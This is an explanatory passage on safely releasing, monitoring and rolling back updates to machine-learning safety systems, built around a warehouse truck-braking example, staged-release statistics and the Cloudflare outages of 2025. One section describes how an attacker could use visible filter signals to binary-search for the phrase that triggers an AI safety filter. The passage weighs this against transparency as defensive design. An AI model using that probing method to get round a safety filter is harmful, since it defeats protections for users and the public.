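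A version history is useful for investigating an incident, but it helps a clinician only if she reads it before using the new version. Under the joint principles on machine learning that American, Canadian and British regulators published in 2021, users should be made aware of modifications and have a way to report concerns to the developer. The EU AI Act will require organizations that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary training, but it does not specify how much training an update should require.

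American law requires vehicle manufacturers to send owners a letter when they recall a model. The letter must describe the defect, the danger and the remedy, and generally has to go out within 60 days of the manufacturer's report to the regulator. A wireless update can arrive much sooner. When Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention, it began sending the software that month, but the regulator expected the letters to go out in February. Drivers may see release notes on the car's screen before they get the letter.

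Recall letters also cover only known defects, so drivers will not get one when an ordinary update introduces an unnoticed weakness. Mohanty and colleagues describe a driver whose Tesla swerved toward a median at high speed after a September 2023 update to its driver-assistance software. Other drivers reported similar problems and were unsure what had changed.

AI laboratories tell customers about changes mainly through release notes and version names. A company that builds a product on a laboratory's model can often choose a fixed version, test it and keep using it until the laboratory retires it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. People who use a chatbot directly usually have less control. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without advance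 warning. It restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, after many people complained.

### Changes that users noticed first

A model's behavior can change even when its version name stays the same, because the software that runs it can change. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traced the problem to three overlapping faults in the company's infrastructure. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different version of the service. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

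Anthropic could have told users that it was investigating before it knew what the faults were, and they could then have checked Claude's work more carefully. Its own tests had not detected the decline, and the complaints were hard to interpret because different users had different symptoms. The company promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the live service.

Anthropic published a second account on April 23, 2026, after weeks of complaints about its programming tool, Claude Code. This time the causes included deliberate changes. In March, the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, to reduce delays. A later change meant to clear old reasoning from idle sessions had a bug that kept deleting it, which made the model forgetful. In April, a new instruction to write more briefly reduced the quality of the model's code. Anthropic had reversed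 or fixed all three by April 20, and the account came about seven weeks after the first change.

None of these changes required new weights, so a company might not think of them as a new model or announce them as one. Claude Code is not a production safety system, but the same kinds of change could weaken a request classifier, and its operators should hear about them too.

### Notices that people will read

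If the company sends warehouse drivers a page of technical details every month, most will soon stop reading, and they may miss an important warning. The company can avoid this by grading each notice by how much drivers must change what they do.

| What the driver must do | How the company tells her |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | An entry in the version history, which she can read if she wishes |
| Watch for something different | A notice of under a minute's reading, which a supervisor goes through at the start of the shift |
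| Use a new procedure or control | Practice on a truck, with no new version on her truck until she has completed it |

A large retraining run might need only an entry in the change history, while a one-line change to the speed at which braking activates might require drivers to practice. Under this system, drivers might receive two or three notices a year instead of twelve.

A manager might choose the lowest grade to save time, much as Boeing sought to avoid simulator training. The safety manager should therefore set the grade, using the negative flips from the test. If several flips have something in common, drivers should get a notice even if total misses have fallen. If nobody knows whether drivers need to act differently, the company should ask a few experienced drivers to review the cases before it decides.

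After the briefing, a supervisor could check that drivers have understood the notice by asking each of them when the new version performs worse than the old one and what they will do in those situations. If many drivers cannot answer, the company should rewrite the notice and delay the update. Drivers who were absent need the same briefing before their first shift with the new version.

### A notice for the truck drivers

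Suppose the version that misses people on ladders is also the only one that reliably recognizes the winter jackets staff will start wearing on Monday. Given more time, the company should retrain it with images of ladders, because a warning is a poor substitute for a repair it could make. Since it cannot do that by Monday, it gives drivers this notice on the Thursday before and goes through it again at the start of their first shift with the update:

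> The camera brake on all trucks changes on Monday, November 2, and **the new version may not stop your truck for a person on a ladder**. The old version was better at this. If you see a ladder in your aisle, slow to walking pace and stop before you reach it. Do not pass until the person has climbed down and moved clear. The new version recognizes the new winter jackets. It also did better in tests with people behind wire shelving, but keep slowing down there as you do now. If you have to brake for someone because the truck did not, park safely and call the safety desk on extension 40 with the truck number, time and aisle, even if nobody was hurt. You will not be blamed for reporting it, and we will tell you what we find by your next shift.

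The notice leaves out the version's overall accuracy, which would not help a driver decide what to do. It also asks her to keep slowing down near wire shelving, because four corrected misses in a test are too few to justify dropping a useful habit.

The reporting instructions require operators to give more than an opinion of the system. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, radiologists could click "agree" or "disagree" at their workstations, and the researchers passed the responses to the developer. Two buttons are quick to use, but they do not record what went wrong or how serious it was. A truck driver who braked in time may not think of a miss as a fault, so the notice describes the event she should look for. The reports go to a person who can check the footage, not directly into the training data.

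## Showing operators what state the software is in

A live indication is a light, sound or line of text that reports one machine's current software state, which is its version, settings, operating mode and any fault or fallback in force. A driver needs one to tell whether the truck she is in has a new braking version and whether its camera is working. A notice cannot show her this, because it only describes how the new version behaves on every truck that has it.

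### When to interrupt

An alarm or a message that the operator must acknowledge makes sense when she has to act differently at once. Information that could affect a decision she is about to make should stay visible. A log is enough for information that only an engineer or investigator will need.

| Information | Interrupt | Keep visible | Log only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | When it needs different handling from the one she last used | While versions that need different handling are in use | The full version number and settings |
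| Active mode | When the system changes mode by itself and she must take over a task | Always | The time and cause of each change |
| Degraded or fallback operation | When she loses protection she relies on | Until full protection returns | Brief faults that the system handles safely by itself |
| Learning | If it starts without permission | Whenever it is on | What each update changed |
| Pending update | If she has to stop work for it | If it will install during her shift | All other pending updates |

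Too many interruptions make the important ones easy to ignore. Suppose sunlight through the loading doors blinds each truck's camera for less than a second, 30 times a shift. If a buzzer sounds each time, the driver hears 30 alarms she doesn't need to act on, and she may ignore the next one, when mud has covered the lens. A better design would slow the truck at once and sound the buzzer only if the camera has not recovered after a second. The truck has to slow immediately because, at 3 meters per second, it would otherwise travel 3 meters before the buzzer sounded.

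An indicator also has to show the actual state, not the intended one. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a light on the control panel went out when the control system signaled a relief valve to close. The valve had stuck open, and more than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak. A truck's screen would have the same flaw if it displayed the version the update server sent instead of the one in the truck's memory. To avoid this, the truck can calculate a checksum (a short number derived from a file's contents) for the weights it has loaded and compare it with the approved value.

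A crashed program cannot report its own failure, so the screen may keep showing "Camera brake on". The braking program should therefore send a signal several times a second to a separate circuit, which changes the display if the signal stops.

### Pilots who lost track of the mode

Mode confusion occurs when a person acts as if a system were in a different state from the one it is in. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, describes the resulting mistakes as a joint breakdown in which the user loses track of the current mode and the system responds differently to the same action depending on its mode. For example, if a mechanic leaves a truck's camera brake off, a driver may head toward a colleague as she usually does, expecting the truck to stop.

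Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied 20 airline pilots on a simulated one-hour flight in a Boeing 737-300. Fourteen had substantial experience flying the aircraft in service, and six were finishing their training on it. The 737-300's flight management system can control the route, height and speed in many modes, and sometimes changes mode without a command from the pilot.

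Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each of the 20 pilots how to abort the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the engines toward takeoff power, so if a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting it, the levers will move forward again. Sixteen pilots did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle, and one of the four who did mention it did not know why it was necessary. Only five pilots predicted the two most important mode indications for the takeoff run, and only one predicted the whole sequence.

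Later, the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The only sign on the main display was that some markings disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. The researchers did not time this precisely, but they concluded that removing something from a display may be a poor way to show a fault. A warehouse truck should therefore show "Camera brake off" when the function fails, instead of just turning off a green light.

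Experienced pilots made some mistakes less often than trainees. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once but forgot to switch on the mode that would use it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the two groups differed greatly on only three of the tasks, and experienced pilots also had gaps in their understanding that routine flights had never exposed. One comment in the debriefing was "I never knew that I did not know this."

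The study was small, and the pilots often described what they would do instead of doing it. In a real aborted takeoff, some of them might have disconnected the throttle. The aircraft's automation is also decades old. Even so, the results suggest that a label such as "mode 3" does little to help someone who does not know what the system does in that mode. A better display would state the consequence, such as "Truck will not brake for people".

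Sarter and Woods argue in a later paper, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, that each added mode gives the operator more to know and keep track of. The warehouse company could reduce this burden by using one signal for all states that require the same response. A driver doesn't need to distinguish a cracked lens from a crashed program if she has to drive at walking pace in both cases.

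### Drivers of partly automated cars

Car drivers can lose track of the mode too. In April 2024, NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which controls steering and speed but requires the driver to supervise. The agency reviewed 956 crashes and found that 467 fell into a few recurring patterns. In 111 of these, the car left the road after the driver inadvertently switched off the automatic steering, for instance by turning the wheel.

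These figures do not show how many drivers believed the car was still steering, or the rate per mile. But a driver who switches off automatic steering by accident is likely to believe it is still on, especially if cruise control maintains the car's speed. The car should then signal clearly that it has stopped steering, since the driver may have only seconds to respond.

A 2019 experiment by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research group, tested the displays in a Mercedes with partial automation. Eighty people watched videos filmed from the driver's seat, and half first received a short explanation of the symbols. Most people in both groups had trouble understanding what was happening when the system had not detected a vehicle ahead. The participants were watching videos rather than driving, but their difficulty suggests that a brief explanation cannot make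 up for an unclear display.

### Silent fallback

A system can also switch to a backup without any sign to the operator. Unlike in mode confusion, she has no indication to misread, so neither training nor closer attention to the display will help.

Suppose a truck's camera model crashes and only the fixed scanner rule remains, as in the Simplex design. The truck still stops for pallets and walls, so the driver sees nothing wrong. If the scanner alone misses 1 person in 50, a truck that stays in this state for 20 working days will meet 100 demands and miss about 2, compared with an expected 0.1 if the camera were working. Zheng and colleagues want components to report when they are unreliable, to prevent silent failures like this.

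AI services can do something similar when a safety filter sends a request to a different model. In early September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a model that reasons longer before answering. It began testing such a system that month. Later in September, paying users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering some of their messages. They complained that ChatGPT did not notify them when it switched.

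Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied on X that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics. He said the switching was temporary and happened message by message, and that users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT.

The new model may well have given better answers to people in distress, but naming the model only on request helps only users who already suspect a switch. The system also chose a model for each message, so a user who asked afterwards could be told which model was handling the current message instead of the earlier one. Labelling each reply with the model that produced it would solve both problems.

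### How much to reveal about a filter

The main argument for saying little is that a clear signal helps people probe the filter. Suppose a dangerous request contains 16 phrases, and one of them triggers the filter. If each reply shows whether the filter fired, an attacker can submit half the phrases, learn which half contains the trigger, and keep halving until they find it, which takes four tests. If the service switches models silently, the attacker has to infer whether the filter fired from the style or quality of the answer, which takes more work and is less reliable.

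Secrecy mostly affects people who have done nothing wrong. In a hypothetical example, 100 of every 100,000 requests are dangerous. The filter catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, or 999, so about 92% of the flagged requests are harmless. If the service doesn't tell those users that it has given them a weaker answer, they may trust it or waste time working out why the quality has dropped.

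An unannounced model change also affects companies that build products on the service. If a hospital tested its software with one model and the service substitutes another, the test results no longer apply to the answers the hospital receives. If each response included the name of the model that produced it, the hospital's software could hold answers from an untested model for review.

A reasonable compromise is to disclose the switch but not the filter's score or the words that triggered it. The company can limit repeated attempts, review accounts that seem to be searching for the boundary, and let legitimate users appeal. Disclosure still gives attackers some information, so the company should test the filter against people who can see the label. If the filter works only when nobody knows it has fired, it is too weak to be the main protection, because determined attackers can often tell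 from the answers that it has.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will require industrial machines to provide some information about their software state from January 20, 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. A machine must identify the installed software it needs to operate safely and be able to provide that information at all times in an easily accessible form. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software and of any change to the software or its configuration, legitimate or not, including a site manager's change to the braking threshold.

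The duty to identify software doesn't require the information to appear on the driver's screen, so a maintenance menu might be enough. Other provisions require that operators be able to read the indicators needed for safe operation from where they control the machine. If a machine has several modes that need different protective measures, each position of the mode selector must be clearly identifiable and correspond to a single mode. Machines that evolve or work with varying autonomy must, where relevant, communicate what they are going to do and why.

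The regulation requires a log of interventions and safety software versions that covers the five years after each upload. Machines with self-evolving behavior or varying autonomy must also be able to record data on their software's safety decisions and keep it for a year. Both records are only for demonstrating compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request.

A company that wants to investigate near misses should therefore keep its own log. The five years also run from the upload, not the end of use, so the legal duty could end while a version is still running. For the trucks, the log should include the version, checksum, threshold, mode and any fault, with a new entry after every change and at least once a minute so that gaps are visible. All the clocks must agree, because an error of a few minutes on the day of an update could lead investigators to blame the wrong version.

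The regulation applies its strictest approval procedures to safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". An outside body must check the product or the manufacturer's quality system. For other devices that detect people, the manufacturer can do the assessment itself if it fully follows recognized standards. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear which procedures apply to a braking model that stays locked between monthly releases.

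A machine may learn in service, but the manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The assessment would therefore have to include the threshold range of 0.4 to 0.5.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, also moves machinery to a different part of the Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that this removes machinery from the direct scope of the Act's technical obligations. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. The Machinery Regulation still takes effect on January 20, 2027, so it may apply for a time without the new AI requirements.

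The European Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards digitalisation and common specifications (Omnibus IV)* (2026) describes a separate package that would amend the regulation again. According to The Brussels Times' *EU deal to expand small business support to mid-sized firms*, negotiators reached a provisional deal that would let manufacturers provide more instructions and compliance documents digitally. The deal still needed formal approval, and the changes the article describes concern paperwork, not live indications to operators.

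### A state table for the warehouse trucks

During a release, some trucks have the new version while others still have the old one. If half the fleet has the update and drivers take whichever truck is free, a driver has a 50% chance of changing versions from one shift to the next. She may remember that one version misses people on ladders and the other misses people behind wire shelving, but forget which truck she is driving. The company should therefore ask drivers to slow down near both ladders and wire shelving on every truck until the release is complete. This takes some extra time, but drivers won't have to remember which version they have.

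The truck can also record which software version each driver last used. When a driver signs on with her card, the truck compares that version with the one it is running and shows her any difference that matters before it will move.

In the table, green means normal driving, yellow means walking pace and red means do not drive. Each color appears with words, because some drivers cannot tell the colors apart. The truck limits its own speed in the yellow states, so protection does not depend on the driver noticing the light. Before using the display, the company should switch off the camera on a test truck in a closed aisle and measure how long drivers take to notice.

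| State | Cause | What the driver sees | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | The approved version is loaded and the camera works | Green: "Camera brake on" | Drive as trained |
| Release in progress | Trucks in the fleet have different versions | Green, with "Slow for ladders and wire shelving" on every truck | Follow both rules, whichever truck she is driving |
| Driver changes versions | Her last truck had a different version | A message at sign-on describing the difference | Read and confirm it before the truck will move |
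| Update waiting | A new version will install after the shift | A small note at sign-on and sign-off | Park at a charger and leave the power on |
| Update installing | The truck is loading and checking a version | Red: "Updating, do not drive" | Take another truck |
| Brief camera fault | Glare blinds the camera for less than a second | No message, but the truck slows | Keep watching the aisle |
| Scanner only | The camera or its model has failed | Yellow and a buzzer: "Camera brake off, walking pace" | Watch for people, park when safe and call the safety desk |
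| Version withdrawn | The company has found a dangerous fault | Yellow and a buzzer: "Do not rely on camera brake, walking pace" | Watch for people and stay at walking pace until green returns |
| Maintenance | A mechanic has switched off a safety function | Red: "Maintenance, do not drive" | Leave the truck for the mechanic |
| State unknown | The braking program has stopped reporting, or the weights have changed without approval | Red and a buzzer: "Stopping", then "Do not drive" | Let the truck stop, secure it and call the safety desk |

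## Releasing in stages, watching the results and going back

Some faults appear only when a new version controls real trucks. A staged release limits the harm from such faults by updating a small part of the fleet first and widening the release if the results are acceptable. Many software companies work this way. *Code Orange* (2025), a plan from Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, describes how each new software version goes first to the company's own employees and then to growing percentages of customers, starting with those who do not pay. If something looks abnormal at any stage, the release system can automatically restore the previous version.

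### What ten trucks can detect

Suppose the warehouse company installs an update on 10 of its 200 trucks for 14 days. Each truck faces 5 demands a day, so the trial covers 700. A version that misses 1 demand in 1,000, like the current one, would miss 0.7 people on average. A version that misses 1 in 200 would miss 3.5. The company decides in advance to stop the release at the third miss. If misses occur independently, this rule halts an update that is as good as the current version about 3% of the time and halts the worse one about 68% of the time.

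The small first stage also protects people when it fails to detect a bad version. In those 14 days, the bad version would cause 2.8 extra misses on ten trucks, compared with 56 on all 200. But it has a 32% chance of passing the first stage, and it would then cause 4 extra misses a day if released to the whole fleet. A second stage of 50 trucks for another 14 days, with a rule to stop at 8 misses, greatly reduces the risk of that release.

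| True miss rate | Stopped at 10 trucks | Stopped at 50 trucks, if it gets that far | Stopped at either stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (harmless) | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| 1 in 500 | 17% | 40% | 50% |
| 1 in 200 | 68% | over 99% | over 99% |

A version that doubled the misses would still have an even chance of passing both stages and reaching the whole fleet. These figures also assume that reviewers find every miss, which would require watching all the footage from the trucks in each stage.

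Near misses can reveal a fault sooner because they are more common. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, argue that developers of self-driving cars should investigate near misses instead of waiting for crashes to accumulate. If the ten trucks braked dangerously late ten times as often as they missed someone, they would make 7 late stops in the fortnight, or 14 if the rate doubled. Halting the update at 13 late stops would stop a harmless update about 3% of the time and catch the doubling 64% of the time, compared with 17% when counting misses. This works only if late stops and misses increase together. A version that failed to brake for people on ladders but braked promptly for everyone else would produce no extra late stops.

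The choice of trucks matters too. Koopman and Wagner warn that a road test can mislead if the vehicles drive only "easy" miles or if their software changes partway through. The ten trucks should therefore cover every kind of site and shift, including the cold store, and the count should start again if the company alters the update. People who work near these trucks bear a risk on everybody else's behalf. Trying changes first on customers who don't pay may be fair when the usual harm is an error page, but a hospital group should not try every update first on the same clinic's patients.

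### Checking the results every day

Stopping at the third miss gives the same protection against false alarms however often the company checks, because the total number of misses never falls. The risk of a false alarm grows if a manager instead tests each day whether the results so far look unusual. Suppose she stops the release whenever a harmless version would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so badly by that day. She would stop after one miss on the first day, two in the first week or three in the fortnight. Each check has less than a 5% chance of a false alarm, but a harmless version would fail at least one of the 14 checks about 10% of the time, and that chance would keep rising for as long as she went on checking.

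A sequential test avoids this problem by allowing for repeated checks from the start. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a standard one during the Second World War. The company keeps a score, which begins at 1. After each demand, it multiplies the score by

(chance of this result if the version misses 1 in 200) / (chance of this result if it misses 1 in 1,000).

Each miss multiplies the score by 0.005/0.001 = 5, and each correct stop multiplies it by 0.995/0.999, or about 0.996. The company halts the release if the score reaches 20 and moves to the next stage if it falls to 0.1. A harmless version has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, even if the company checks after every demand. The bad version has at most a 1 in 10 chance of passing.

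| Misses so far | Halt if they occur within | Pass after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 574 demands (day 12) |
| 1 | never | 977 demands (day 20) |
| 2 | 57 demands (day 2) | 1,379 demands (day 28) |
| 3 | 459 demands (day 10) | 1,781 demands (day 36) |

This test passes fewer bad versions than the fixed two-week test does, but the company can't know in advance how long the test will take. A version that misses 1 in 500 demands would usually pass, because the score compares only the two rates in the formula. The company could set up the score to detect a miss rate of 1 in 500 instead, but then even a version with no misses would need 2,300 demands to pass, which would take ten trucks 46 days.

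### Counting the old version's record

Ten trucks collect evidence slowly, while the old version may have years of safe operation behind it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out how much of such a record a company can count toward a new version of a self-driving car, using deaths per mile.

Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each possible death rate and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. But an assessor rarely has good reasons for a complete set of starting probabilities. In conservative Bayesian inference, she makes only a few statements she can defend, then calculates the worst conclusion consistent with them.

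In the main example, the assessor wants 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. The developer aimed to make it 100 times safer. Before any road testing, design checks and simulation have made her 90% confident that it succeeded. In the worst case, the other 10% of her belief belongs to a car barely more dangerous than a human driver, since that is the hardest kind of bad car to rule out. After a number of miles without a death, her confidence is at least

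0.9*G* / (0.9*G* + 0.1*H*),

where *G* is the chance of such a record for a car that meets the goal and *H* is the chance for one at the human rate. After 69 million miles, *G* is 99% and *H* is 47%, which gives 95%. A widely cited RAND Corporation method, which uses no earlier evidence, requires 275 million miles. If the assessor had started with only 10% confidence in the goal, she would need 476 million.

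Suppose version A has driven those 69 million miles and the developer replaces it with version B. The assessor believes, with some confidence, that B is "no worse than" A. The table shows how many miles B must drive without a death to support the same claim.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Miles that B must drive |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last row looks paradoxical because, even with A's clean record and 80% confidence in B, the assessor needs more than twice the 69 million miles that A needed from scratch. Zhao and colleagues explain that she had 90% confidence that A met the engineering goal, but for B she has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than A.

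A longer record for A can even make the requirement for B stricter. At first, more safe miles from A help, because they make it less likely that both versions are dangerous. But they cannot rule out that A is very safe and B is dangerous, and after enough miles this becomes the main remaining doubt.

The practical remedy is to collect direct evidence about B as well. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, include a starting belief about safety both before and after a change. Their example is a car whose software stays the same while winter gives way to summer and the share of difficult driving situations falls from 14% to 9%. They find that 1,000 winter situations without a failure replace about 120 summer ones. They also report that adding those 1,000 winter situations to 200 failure-free summer ones raises confidence from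 84% to 90%. The two results are hard to reconcile, because by the formula above a rise of that size would take about 550 summer situations. Their broader finding, that old evidence helps only up to a limit, doesn't depend on exactly how many summer situations the winter ones replace.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. For an update, a developer's optimism is a poor basis for confidence that B is no worse. The warehouse company could base its confidence on its release history. If 2 of its last 20 releases turned out worse in service, it could reasonably start at 90% and adjust that figure using the paired test on recorded cases.

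This kind of calculation can also determine how quickly a release expands. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a method by Bishop and colleagues that ties staged deployment to conservative estimates of how long the system will run without failing. The developer limits exposure at first and can increase it as safe operation improves the estimate.

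### Monitoring after full release

Once every truck has the update, the company has no trucks on the old version for comparison. Some results also arrive late. A cancer that a screening program misses may not come to light for a year or more. If the developer releases a new version every quarter, the faulty one may be several versions old by then. Recent versions also look better than they are, because most of the patients they missed have not yet had a diagnosis. The developer should record which version handled each patient and compare versions only after equal periods of follow-up. Having a second reader check a random sample of the scans the program cleared gives an earlier warning.

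Reviewers also need a way to tell a stop that prevented an accident from a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad describe judging such actions against data from before the intervention. Reviewers could judge, without seeing the model's score, whether a truck would have come within a meter of the person if it had kept going. If they can't tell from the footage, a simulation may help.

The log also has to distinguish misses from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad show that recording failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to be cautious. Official records may also be incomplete. Afdideh and colleagues point out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because it is not a reportable event.

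To decide when a change in the number of misses is more than chance, the company can set a control limit, a value at which somebody must act. The change plan sets it at 3 misses a week in a tenth of the fleet's footage. The company could instead raise the limit to 4 or keep a running total, which engineers call a cumulative sum chart. Each week, reviewers add the misses they found to the total and subtract 1, but never let it fall below zero. The company acts when the total reaches 4. The table gives the average wait before each rule triggers.

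| Rule | Harmless version | Twice as many misses | Five times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 misses in a week | 29 weeks | 6 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
| 4 misses in a week | 174 weeks | 19 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Running total of 4 | 106 weeks | 9 weeks | 2 weeks |

The running total detects a doubling much sooner than the weekly limit of 4, because it adds up results from slightly bad weeks. The plan's existing rule is the fastest, but under it the company would withdraw a good version about every 29 weeks. That may be acceptable if the company can restore the previous version within an hour. If restoring it takes a week, managers will be tempted to dismiss the alarm.

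Someone with the authority to stop the system must be available whenever it is running. In the warehouse, any driver should be able to park their truck, and any shift supervisor should be able to slow a whole site to walking pace. The safety manager or a deputy on call should be able to withdraw the version from the fleet without asking the development team. Restarting should be harder than stopping and require a written explanation of what caused the stop. Nobody should be penalized for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary, or the next person will hesitate to stop the system.

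### AEGIS

AEGIS, the software that Afdideh and colleagues tested on sepsis prediction, automates some of these decisions. After each retraining, it gives the new version one of four results and separately decides whether to raise an alarm about the version already in use. The sepsis test used the following limits.

| Result for the new version | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reject | It catches fewer than 65% of sepsis cases |
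| Clinical review | It catches fewer than 66%, clears fewer than 60% of patients without sepsis, or catches over 1.5 points less than the first version |
| Conditional approval | It passes those checks, but the new patients differ moderately from earlier ones |
| Approve | It passes the checks |

A separate alarm is useful because the two questions can have different answers. If the version in use is failing and the new one is good, the hospital should install the update quickly. If both are failing, the hospital has no safe version to install and needs another way to protect patients.

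Afdideh and colleagues tested AEGIS in 11 rounds. It approved the new version in eight rounds and gave each of its other three results, including rejection, once. It raised the alarm twice, once with an approval and once with the rejection. In the rejected round, the researchers had corrupted 25,000 records, and the new version caught only 42.8% of cases. They designed the last five rounds to produce particular decisions, so the test shows that the logic works as intended but not how well it would find unexpected faults.

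AEGIS sent the contaminated version, which caught 70.2% of cases, for clinical review. It then approved the next version, which caught 69.7%, while raising the alarm about the version in use. Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that without the alarm channel the same checks would have sent that version for review too. Accepting a slightly weaker replacement may be reasonable when the current version is in danger. But in this round the danger came from 100 records that the researchers had distorted, and a hospital might prefer to have a clinician review the replacement before lowering the standard.

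The alarm may also be too insensitive to ordinary changes. It depends partly on a measure of how much new patients differ from earlier ones, which runs from 0 to 1, with the alarm limit set at 0.90. In the comparison of two real hospitals, no batch reached that limit, and even batches of 1,000 patients averaged only 0.54. The alarm is reserved for extreme changes, so a hospital would need other checks to detect a moderate change that harms performance.

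A second test used brain tumor scans from different groups of patients. AEGIS approved five of 12 updates. It rejected the last five because they scored lower on the fixed test set than the best version so far, although all were above the minimum. Most of them scored higher on the newly arriving scans than that version had. Rejecting them protects the kinds of patients in the fixed test set, but if a hospital's patients have permanently changed, the same rule could deny them a better model. The researchers describe the limits they set as illustrative, and nobody has yet tested the system in live clinical use.

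### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Monitoring and rollback are harder when a change reaches everyone within seconds. Cloudflare's Bot Management filter uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request to a website is to come from a program instead of a person. The model uses a file listing the features, or traits of a request, that it should consider. To keep up with attackers, Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network. The filter protects websites and is not a production safety system in the sense used here, but a filter for dangerous AI requests could receive updates in the same way.

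*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the chief executive's account (Prince, 2025), traces the failure to a database change at 11:05 UTC. Engineers were gradually giving users access to more information about the database. The query that built the feature file did not specify which part of the database to read, so it began to return duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software allowed up to 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software that routed traffic crashed.

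Visitors to many websites saw error pages. On an older version of the routing software, nothing crashed, but every request received a bot score of zero. Customers who had set Cloudflare to block bots would have blocked many real people. A check that looked only for crashes would have missed this less visible failure.

Cloudflare made the database change in stages, but the file the database produced went to the whole network at once. The staging made the fault harder to diagnose, because whether a file was good or bad depended on which part of the database had produced it. As a result, the network kept recovering and failing again for a time. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate systems, also went down by coincidence, and engineers suspected an attack.

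| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:28 | First errors in customer traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects a problem |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the file is the cause |
| 14:24 | They stop new files and finish testing an earlier one |
| 14:30 | The earlier file reaches the network and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services are working |

Engineers took over two hours to identify the cause. They worked on several repairs at once, and the fastest, restoring an earlier file, took another 53 minutes. A record of every recent change, including changes to databases that feed the model, might have shortened the diagnosis.

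Sending each file to a few machines first would have revealed the crash within minutes, because a machine that loaded the bad file failed almost at once. A developer who has to update a bot filter every few minutes can use a short stage like this to catch crashes and wildly wrong scores, but needs longer monitoring to catch a small rise in the number of bots the filter misses.

### Rehearsing the rollback

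An untested emergency control can itself cause a failure. On December 5, less than three weeks later, Cloudflare was changing its software to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw. It released the change gradually, but an internal testing tool could not handle it, so engineers switched the tool off through a system that reached every server within seconds. The off switch had worked on other types of rule, but nobody had used it on the type involved here, and doing so exposed a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the error affected customers accounting for about 28% of its web traffic and lasted about 25 minutes, until engineers reversed the change.

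Security controls had also slowed the response to both outages by keeping staff from the tools they needed. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), a follow-up from May, says the company has since created backup access for 18 key services and held a drill with more than 200 people. Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes in stages with automatic rollback. If the filter can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one. If there is no old file, it lets traffic through.

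Letting traffic through when a filter fails is sensible if the alternative is to cut off a website. Doing the same with a filter that blocks dangerous AI requests would remove the protection, so its developer might prefer to refuse some kinds of request until the filter works again.

Several things can make a rollback impossible or unsafe, even if the company has kept the old version.

| Obstacle | Example in the warehouse | Preparation |
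|---|---|---|
| Changed data format | The old version can't read settings that the new one has saved | Save both formats until the old version is no longer needed |
| Security hole | An outsider could use a flaw in the old code to switch off the brake | Test a copy of the old version with only that flaw repaired |
| Retrained operators | Drivers now rely on an override button that the old version lacks | Brief them again before they drive |
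| Changed surroundings | Staff wear winter jackets that the old version often misses | Keep trucks at walking pace until a suitable version is ready |

The last row applies to the update in the notice to drivers. Going back to the old version would restore protection for people on ladders but remove it for people in the new jackets, so after Monday the company has no fully safe version to return to. It should know this before the release.

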